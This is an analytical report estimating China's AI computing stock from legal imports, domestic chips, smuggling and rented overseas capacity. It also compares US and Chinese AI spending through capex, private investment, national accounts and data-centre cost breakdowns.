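Legal imports are the best-established part of the count. ChinaTalk takes its numbers for them from Epoch AI's data, so they can't independently confirm Epoch AI's own figure for China.

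The chips sold to China span several generations of export rules. Before October 2022, Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100, and bought about 198,000. That figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's portion. Over the next year, customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. They then bought 1.5 million H20s. The H800s provided 116,000 H100e, more than half as much as the H20s, even though there were thirteen times as many H20s. AMD's sales add only about 22,000 H100e.

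Legal imports have grown little since. The US government began allowing H200 sales in December 2025, but Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips draws on Epoch AI's data for Huawei and on company reports for most of the others:

| Chip or designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
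| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller designers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Huawei made about half of these chips but supplies more than three-quarters of the computing power. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting chips to H100e. For the 910B alone, 600,000 chips equal anywhere from 170,000 to 243,000 H100e, depending on which published speed is used. Some counts for smaller designers stop in mid-2025, and ChinaTalk doubts that all Chinese chips reach their rated speeds. The 904,000 also includes Huawei chips with foreign processors and memory, so it overstates what China can make from its own supplies.

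### Smuggled chips

Analysts estimate smuggling by collecting the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, then judging how much more went undetected. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

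Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and CNAS's researchers found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers have reasons to exaggerate. The researchers used such evidence in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of outcomes. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

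ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. An earlier run had given 240,000, before executives of the server maker Supermicro were accused of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That case alone raised the median by 30%.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which approaches the same quantity from two sides. On the export side, it lists alleged cases of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. It discounts them for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales up for undetected cases. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of all diversion has been detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are near that level. It allows for anything from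 10% to 80%, which would put the true total between 1.25 and 10 times the confirmed cases. The median estimate from the export side is 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. Reporters have found dozens of sellers, with volumes ranging from a few hundred chips to more than ten thousand. Epoch AI also allows for chips that bypass the market, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e. Blending the two estimates gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

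| Smuggled compute (H100e) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS figure here is lower than 140,000 because Epoch AI converted it to H100e, assuming that about a third of the chips were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree somewhat about the number of chips (280,000 against 216,000) but more about which chips they were. Epoch AI thinks about half were the much faster Blackwells, and both the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting from the Chinese market support that. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e is therefore the better central estimate, and using it would raise ChinaTalk's overall total to about 3 million.

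Epoch AI's range is still probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces error less when their errors are correlated, and these two share some cases. The export side also depends heavily on two companies, since alleged shipments by Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) make up nine-tenths of the list.

The Megaspeed case has since become more confusing. Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Grunewald also cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unknown how many of those chips Megaspeed itself had bought.

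Trade records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on smugglers being caught. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At about $17,700 per H100e, the value in the Supermicro case, this would buy 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. That share is plausible for one country among several. However, the gap may include ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. It is therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it is too imprecise to show whether the total was 300,000 or a million H100e.

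Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags*, a December 2026 newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If those chips provide as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's machines (500,000 to 900,000 H100e), 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to 1.35 million H100e. This is above Epoch AI's median, but it may include chips smuggled over most of an additional year.

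### Chips rented abroad

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance use Nvidia chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Tencent's 15,000 chips equal about 37,500 H100e, so reaching ChinaTalk's estimate of just over a million would take 27 such deals. The estimate relies on much bigger projects, above all the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. ChinaTalk's simulation draws a size for each known project from a range. It then adds ranges, based on tender documents and news reports, for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applies a multiplier for unreported rentals. Chip counts are confirmed for only a few sites. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves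 Chinese companies, and none would answer.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower bounds instead. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million belonged to companies that rent out computing power. King subtracted what the leading American AI developers use, which left 11 million, and further deductions reduced that to about 9 million. China's rentals must be far below this upper bound, because it includes the capacity that every other cloud customer in the world rents. Reported Chinese rentals add up to a lower bound of 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. Some deals must be unreported, so a reasonable guess is between 670,000 and ChinaTalk's estimate of a million.

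The US government does not seem to know either. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping Chinese rentals abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Estimates from 2025 may therefore soon be out of date.

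During training, chips exchange data constantly with each other but hardly at all with the developer's office, so a cluster in Johor works as well for a team in Beijing as for one in Singapore. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk is therefore unconvincing when it argues that Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of ChinaTalk suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

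Counts of rented and smuggled chips can also overlap. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, and its missing 50,000 chips were either still in Southeast Asia or had gone to China. If an analyst counts everything Megaspeed imported as rented capacity and also adds the missing chips to the smuggling total, those chips are counted twice.

### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need to do what it does. A different analyst made this estimate, and the two analysts compared numbers only after both had finished. The second estimate also came to about 2.8 million H100e.

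The calculation starts with inference. ChinaTalk estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running day and night. The largest category, at about 50,000 H100e, is requests that companies send to AI models from their own software. Chinese data on these requests are scarce, so ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reported around 200 organisations using over a trillion tokens a year and 9,000 using over 10 billion, which adds up to at least 290 trillion tokens a year. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, serving them takes about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then adds a guess for other American providers and assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total.

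For training, ChinaTalk starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. It raises this figure by half, because it believes Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and multiplies the result across five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five connected to the state or the military. Including video models and other work, its estimate for training is 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster running four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip.

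The remaining steps are:

inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

training chips = 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

whole stock = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 55% allows for low demand at night and spare capacity. The 20% is the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, and dividing by it multiplies the estimate by five. ChinaTalk chose 20% after conversations with others in the field and considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 5.6 million to 1.9 million.

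Some evidence supports a low figure. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* describes how companies and local governments with little technical knowledge rushed to buy chips, many of which ended up in small, scattered data centres that were hard to use or had no customers.

But the calculation appears to count idle time twice. The 559,000 H100e that ChinaTalk divides by 20% already includes idle inference chips and training clusters between runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, ChinaTalk should divide only the compute in use at that moment. This is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the year), or 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million, half the published figure.

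The two estimates are also hard to reconcile once rented chips are included. Companies pay for rented chips whether they use them or not, so they have good reason to keep them busy. If the million rented H100e in the supply-side count were in use just 26% of the time, they would do all the work in the demand-side estimate, leaving none for the chips inside China.

Official token statistics point the other way. Daily use in China rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures republished by the Fujian provincial government (2026). A reader of ChinaTalk calculated that 140 trillion tokens a day would imply 7.3 million H100e, which matches ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e. But that rate must be far too low for most of the traffic. ChinaTalk's own figures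 for casual chatbot users (300 million people, 1,000 tokens a day each, 1,000 H100e in all) imply 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e, and at that rate 140 trillion a day would need under half a million H100e. Small models need less computing power per token, and chips process the tokens in a prompt much faster than they write new ones. Without knowing the mix of models and of prompt and output tokens, nobody can convert a token count into a chip count to within a factor of ten.

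The agreement at 2.8 million is therefore weak evidence for that total. Any total between 1.9 and 4.8 million would have fitted both ranges, and the demand-side figure would have been different if its author had chosen 15% or 25%. ChinaTalk acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described the result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either method supports. The supply-side count deserves more weight, because at least two of its four parts rest largely on company accounts and sales data.

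### The official Chinese total

The Chinese government's National Data Administration reported in June 2026 that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1.59 million petaFLOP/s by the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the report, does not give the numerical precision of those operations. The total would equal about 800,000 H100e at 8 bits, or about 1.6 million at 16 bits.

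The Chinese coverage answers the question. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the figure as "159万PFlops(FP16)", and FP16 means 16-bit arithmetic. The conversion is then

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is about 1.8 million H100e. The official total is 11% lower, which is close for figures from such different sources, and it makes the top of ChinaTalk's range, 3 million H100e, look less likely. The official total cannot confirm ChinaTalk's figure for each source of chips, because more Huawei chips and fewer smuggled ones would give the same sum.

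It is unclear what the official figure includes. It could include smuggled chips, because selling them is not illegal within China, as well as older chips that ChinaTalk leaves out. It probably excludes chips still in warehouses.

The figure has also grown suspiciously fast. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the government research institute CAICT, put the total at 788,000 petaFLOP/s in June 2025, also at 16 bits. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reported a figure of 780,000 from the head of the National Data Administration that August. For the total to double by December, China would have had to install about 800,000 H100e in half a year. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in during the whole of 2025, and the 800,000 or so chips that Huawei made that year would add at most about 650,000. Half a year's supply from both sources would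 therefore be under 600,000. Some of the increase probably came from better reporting, or from chips from earlier years that had only just come into use.

The government can directly observe only part of the total. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that its national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of December 2025. That is 54% of the total for that date. The rest presumably came from reports by operators and local governments, some of which had promised to build a certain capacity. *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) gives the latest total, the industry ministry's figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s for the end of March 2026. This equals 1.9 million H100e if the ministry also counts at 16 bits.

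### From 5% to 14%

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the world total, while Epoch AI's ownership data give all Chinese companies just over 5%. The two hardly disagree about the chips they both count. The difference comes from what ChinaTalk adds:

| ChinaTalk's count, step by step | H100e added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1,161,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
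| Other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The first row covers roughly the same chips as Epoch AI's 5% figure. ChinaTalk's share is slightly higher partly because it includes A100s that China bought before 2022, when Epoch AI's sales data begin. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Including them at its median estimate of 660,000 raises the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%, close to the 10% it estimates from customs data for compute located in China.

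Smuggled and rented chips are already in the world total, so counting them as Chinese means taking them out of other countries' shares.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggling and King's figure of 670,000 for rentals, which together would be 49% of a total of 2.7 million. Chips from Chinese designers make up only 4.5% of the world total.

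## How AI investment is valued in money

Money is often easier to trace than chips, because listed companies have to publish what they spend and statistical agencies publish what a whole country invests. Analysts can therefore compare spending even where they can't count hardware. But "AI investment" can mean any of three things. Capital expenditure (capex) is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Private investment is the money that venture capital funds and other investors put into AI companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. National accounts investment is the investment recorded in the statistics that governments use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP).

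The size of the gap between countries depends heavily on which kind of spending is counted. In 2025 the United States outspent China by about seven to one in capital expenditure and by 23 to one in private investment.

### What the large companies spend

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly half a trillion dollars on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the investment firm Vanguard, gives a lower total of $416 billion. Some of the difference may come from finance leases, which are in effect purchases on credit. Only some companies include them in the capex they announce, so Epoch AI used financial filings to add new finance leases to cash spending for all five.

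The totals for 2026 are closer together. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of $745 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Vanguard's figure is $777 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects more than $785 billion from six companies, according to the business news service Caixin Global. These figures are plans and forecasts, but they are unlikely to be far off because most of the year has passed.

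Chinese companies spend much less. Caixin Global reports that in the quarter to June 2026, capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan at Alibaba, 52.8 billion at Tencent and 11.4 billion at Baidu. Together they spent about $20 billion at the market exchange rate, less than two-thirds of the $31.1 billion that Meta alone spent.

Spending in a single quarter can mislead. In the next quarter, Alibaba's capex fell by about 25% to 50.5 billion yuan, while Tencent's rose by more than half to 81.4 billion. Tencent's spending was 527% higher than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), which implies that it spent only about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025. Alibaba attributed part of its year-on-year increase to fluctuations in its purchasing cycle and higher prices for chip components, according to *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度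 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Computing power has therefore grown more slowly than these spending figures suggest.

Estimates for the whole Chinese industry vary more than the American ones:

| Capex, $ billion | US, 2025 | China, 2025 | US, 2026 | China, 2026 | US ÷ China, 2026 |
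|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | – | – | 350–470 | over 70 | 5–6.7 |
| Capital Group | 425 | 57 | 791 | 118 | 6.7 |
| Moody's | – | 65 | over 785 | 140–165 | 4.8–5.6 |

The first row comes from Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025), which forecast Chinese spending at 15% to 20% of the American total. The American range in the table is calculated from that percentage. Within a year, spending in both countries had far exceeded the forecast, but the ratio held up fairly well. The figures from Capital Group, an investment manager, are in Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026).

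Much of the uncertainty about China comes from companies that publish little. ByteDance and Huawei are among the country's biggest spenders on AI, but neither is listed, so they don't have to report capex every quarter as Alibaba does. Subtracting the spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu from estimates of China's total gives a rough idea of what is missing. Lee reports that the three spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 131.9 billion in the second. If Baidu's spending then held steady and the fourth quarter matches the third, they will have spent about 480 billion yuan over the year, or $72 billion. Capital Group's estimate of the total is $118 billion and Moody's is at least $140 billion, so other companies must account for roughly 40% to 55% of it, with ByteDance probably the largest.

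### What capex includes and leaves out

Headline capex includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the ordinary servers that every large company replaces. Tencent's capex covers land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property as well as data centres, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex would go to AI, Silicon Canals reports.

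A cruder method gives a similar answer. According to Vanguard, the hyperscalers' capex was $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023, before most of the AI boom. If their non-AI capex had stayed at about $155 billion a year, AI would account for $261 billion (63%) of their capex in 2025 and $622 billion (80%) in 2026. Non-AI capex has probably grown somewhat, so 75% for 2026 looks about right.

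Leases distort the figures in the opposite direction. A company that rents a data centre under an ordinary lease pays for it over many years as an operating cost, so the building never appears in its capex. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in their note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that headline capex could increasingly understate AI infrastructure for this reason. The six American companies that Moody's follows have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre lease commitments, of which more than $820 billion is for leases that haven't started. The $1.2 trillion shouldn't be added to a year's capex, because the payments are spread over the life of the leases and the landlord may also have reported the same building as its own capex.

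In China the equivalent problem is computing power that companies rent or buy in advance. Tencent had negative free cash flow of 69.1 billion yuan in the September quarter, meaning that after investment it spent that much more cash than it received. Without its prepayments for computing power, free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). The prepayments were therefore about 86 billion yuan, more than the company's capex for the quarter. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, so they do not appear in its capex payments. At least some of the money probably went to rented capacity, though Tencent did not give a breakdown.

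Capex also covers a company's spending wherever it builds, so it corresponds to compute counted by owner rather than by location. Chinese companies build abroad too, and Goldman Sachs describes their plans for data centres across Asia, the Middle East and Latin America.

Finally, the 2026 figures depend on plans that companies can change. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it spent nearly a third of that amount in two quarters of 2026. But in November its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might reduce its long-term computing targets and overall investment because of changes in computing policy around the world (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). American companies also face constraints. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of the five largest would exceed the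 cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that pace.

### Money raised by AI companies

Private investment gives the most lopsided comparison between the United States and China. Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Lee cites. These figures measure fundraising, which reflects how much investors expect from young companies. They are a poor guide to how many chips a country installs, because a start-up can spend the money on salaries or marketing, or leave it in the bank. They also exclude what established companies pay for out of their own profits, which is how Alibaba and Google have financed most of their data centres.

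A few deals dominate the American total. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, two-thirds of all venture funding for AI worldwide. Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the same quarter, more than the $12.4 billion the AI Index counted for all of 2025. Some of that increase must be real, because the quarterly amount was up 185% on a year earlier. But the two figures come from datasets with different methods. The 185% increase implies that Chinese start-ups raised $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of the AI Index's total for that year, so the AI Index figure is probably somewhat low.

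These figures also leave out state money. China launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in 2025. If the fund had invested everything in one year and the AI Index had counted it, the Chinese total would have risen by more than 70%. China's three big state-controlled telecom operators also build data centres and sell cloud services, but their spending is in neither the private-investment figures nor the capex of the internet companies. The American government allocated about $7.2 billion to federal AI contracts through March 2026, which is small beside what American investors and companies provide. Including state spending would therefore narrow the gap between the two countries, though nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much.

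Adding private investment to capex to get a country's total AI investment counts some of the money twice. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays the money to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company uses it to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker then has its cash back as revenue and still owns part of the developer. Private investment goes up by $10 billion when the developer raises the money, and capex goes up by another $10 billion when the cloud company buys the chips. The sum is $20 billion, but the country has only $10 billion worth of new chips.

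The same overlap occurs whenever a developer raises money from investors and spends it on rented servers, even if no chip maker is involved. This inflates the American total more than the Chinese one, because American developers raise much more money and rent much of their computing power.

### AI in the national accounts

National accounts avoid most of this double counting. They include a server once, when a business in the country installs it, and leave out the share sales that financed it. They also cover every company, listed or not. But they have no category for AI, so economists have to infer how much of the investment is for AI.

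Epoch AI does this for the United States in three parts:

AI infrastructure = computer investment above its earlier trend + data-centre construction + networking equipment

The first part starts with business investment in computers and related equipment, which includes office laptops. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in this investment's share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. The second part comes directly from the Census Bureau's construction survey.

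Official statistics on communications equipment also cover telephone networks, so Epoch AI estimates the third part, networking equipment, from company accounts. It uses the revenue of Arista, which makes network switches, and an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Arista had 19% of the world market for Ethernet switches in data centres. These figures imply a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025, of which Epoch AI assigns 70%, or $25 billion, to the United States. It then adds Nvidia's separate networking products.

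*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI investment was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Its better known figure of 1.4% (1.5% in the first version), up from 0.7% before the boom, covers all computing infrastructure, including the ordinary computers that businesses would have bought anyway.

Both shares are smaller than company capex would suggest. In *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, Klein (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capex in the same quarter, equal to about 2% of US GDP. National investment in computing infrastructure, at 1.4% of GDP, would be about $105 billion, so at least $45 billion of the five companies' capex, or 30%, must have gone on other things or been spent abroad. Foreign data centres could explain most of the gap,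 because Epoch AI's 70% figure for the American share of networking equipment reflects roughly how much of their capex the hyperscalers spend at home. Warehouses, offices and land would also account for some of it.

AI investment adds less to GDP than its share of GDP suggests when the equipment is imported. Statisticians calculate GDP as consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If an American company installs a $3 million rack of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and GDP stays the same. After subtracting imports, the Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their measure is broader than Epoch AI's because it also includes software and power facilities.

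Subtracting imports may remove too much, because the import price of Nvidia's chips includes the profit on design work done in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that official statistics omit most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States and have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points as a result.

The investment share is more useful for measuring compute than the contribution to growth, because a server does the same work wherever it was made. It is also the only one of the three money measures tied to a country's territory. Its weakness is that it relies on a trend line to estimate what businesses would have spent without AI. Soto and colleagues point out that such estimates become less reliable over time, as other changes affect that spending. If companies have been cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, for example, the method understates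 AI investment.

### China's 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on a nationwide network of data centres running mainly on domestic chips. The figure was soon widely cited as evidence that China was about to catch up. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a short note by a policy research firm, raised two objections.

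The first concerns scale. The money would be spread over five years:

2 trillion yuan ÷ 5 = 400 billion yuan, or about $59 billion a year

American hyperscalers were due to spend about $760 billion in 2026, nearly 13 times China's annual average. At that rate, they would match China's five-year total in less than five months.

The second objection is that the number was not new. In January 2025, China's economic planning agency, data administration and industry ministry issued guidelines for building national data infrastructure. At the launch, officials projected that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium concludes that Bloomberg reported an old figure as a scoop.

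Trivium is right about the scale, but its second point is less certain. The total and the period match, so a common origin is likely, but "data infrastructure" could cover more than AI data centres. The plan could also be a more specific version of the earlier projection. Lee describes it as a proposal the authorities were reportedly considering, with details still unsettled.

The January wording was that officials expected the programme to *drive* 2 trillion yuan of investment, which suggests that the total includes private companies' spending and is not a sum in the state budget. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are together on course to spend about 480 billion yuan in 2026, more than the plan's annual average. If the 2 trillion yuan includes their data centres, the plan may add very little to the investment that was going to happen anyway.

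Under Moody's forecast for 2026, if the plan is entirely separate from the Chinese companies' own capex, China's total would be $199–224 billion a year, and the American companies would spend 3.5 to 3.9 times as much. If the plan overlaps completely with that capex, they would spend 4.8 to 5.6 times as much. The true ratio is probably somewhere between these. The gap is wide even under the assumption most favourable to China, and the comparison excludes any American public spending.

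### What a data centre's money buys

Only some of this spending goes on chips. In the most detailed recent breakdown, the broker Bernstein put the cost of an AI data centre at about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It assumed that each rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs $5.9 million, including $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the facility around it.

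| Component | Share of cost | $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (GPUs) | 39% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary processors, storage and other server parts | about 6% | 2.1 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.5 |
| Power and cooling equipment | about 33% | 11.6 |
| Building, land and other costs | about 9% | 3.1 |

Bernstein gives the shares for GPUs, networking, and mechanical and electrical systems. The other two rows are what remains of the hardware and facility costs. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. If Bernstein counted cooling separately from the other mechanical systems, the building's share would be closer to 5%.

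At a gross margin of around 70%, Nvidia's profit is about 29% of total spending on the data centre, more than the cost of the building. TSMC and other chip manufacturers get only about 3% to 4%.

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ partly because some count only the power used by servers, while others count the power used by the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Because of cooling and other overheads, a whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its servers, so this equals $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to Bernstein's figure. Nvidia's estimate is higher, at $50–60 billion, and Bernstein thinks this is because Nvidia was assuming later, more expensive chips. For Vera Rubin, the generation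 after Blackwell, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports about 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone.

Bernstein's breakdown, applied to the hyperscalers, shows that capex is only loosely tied to computing power. If 75% of capex is for AI and 39% of that buys GPUs, only about 29 cents of each dollar goes to AI chips. That share also changes from year to year, because a company has to build the data center's shell and connect the power before it can install servers. Microsoft added $68 billion of physical assets in the second half of 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes 39% to buildings and 57% to computing equipment.

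Buildings also last much longer than chips. Economists account for this with a capital recovery factor, the fraction of an asset's price that its owner must earn each year to recover that price with interest over the asset's working life. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities. Applied to the $30 billion and $14 billion above, these factors give annual capital costs of $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion. Hardware therefore makes up 68% of the initial outlay but 80% of the annual capital cost. A country that stopped buying chips would lose most of the value of its investment within a few years, although its buildings and substations would last for decades.

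The breakdown for China is probably different. Goldman Sachs says that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, well above Bernstein's 39% for GPUs. Moody's finds that Chinese data centres cost less per megawatt, partly because land and construction are cheaper. But if building and land are only about a tenth of the cost, halving them would save 5%, so any large saving has to come from the equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that hardware for an American data centre with nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks would cost just over $5.6 billion, while hardware for a Chinese data centre would cost nearly $4.2 billion, which is 25% less but buys far fewer units.

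## Exchange rates, purchasing power and the price of compute

Chinese companies report their spending in yuan, so any comparison with American spending depends on how the analyst converts it. At the market exchange rate, 100 billion yuan is about $15 billion. At purchasing power parity, which is based on what the money buys inside China, it is more than $29 billion. Using the second method would roughly halve the ratio of American to Chinese AI spending, but China would still have the same number of chips.

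### Two ways to convert yuan into dollars

The market exchange rate is the price at which people trade one currency for another. For the yuan, the usual reference is the central parity rate, a weighted average of the prices that dealers offer before the market opens each morning. The yuan may then rise or fall by up to 2% from that rate during the day, according to Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7052 against USD Thursday* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the rate was 6.7050 yuan to the dollar, the yuan's strongest level since July 2022, according to Yicai's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High* (2026).

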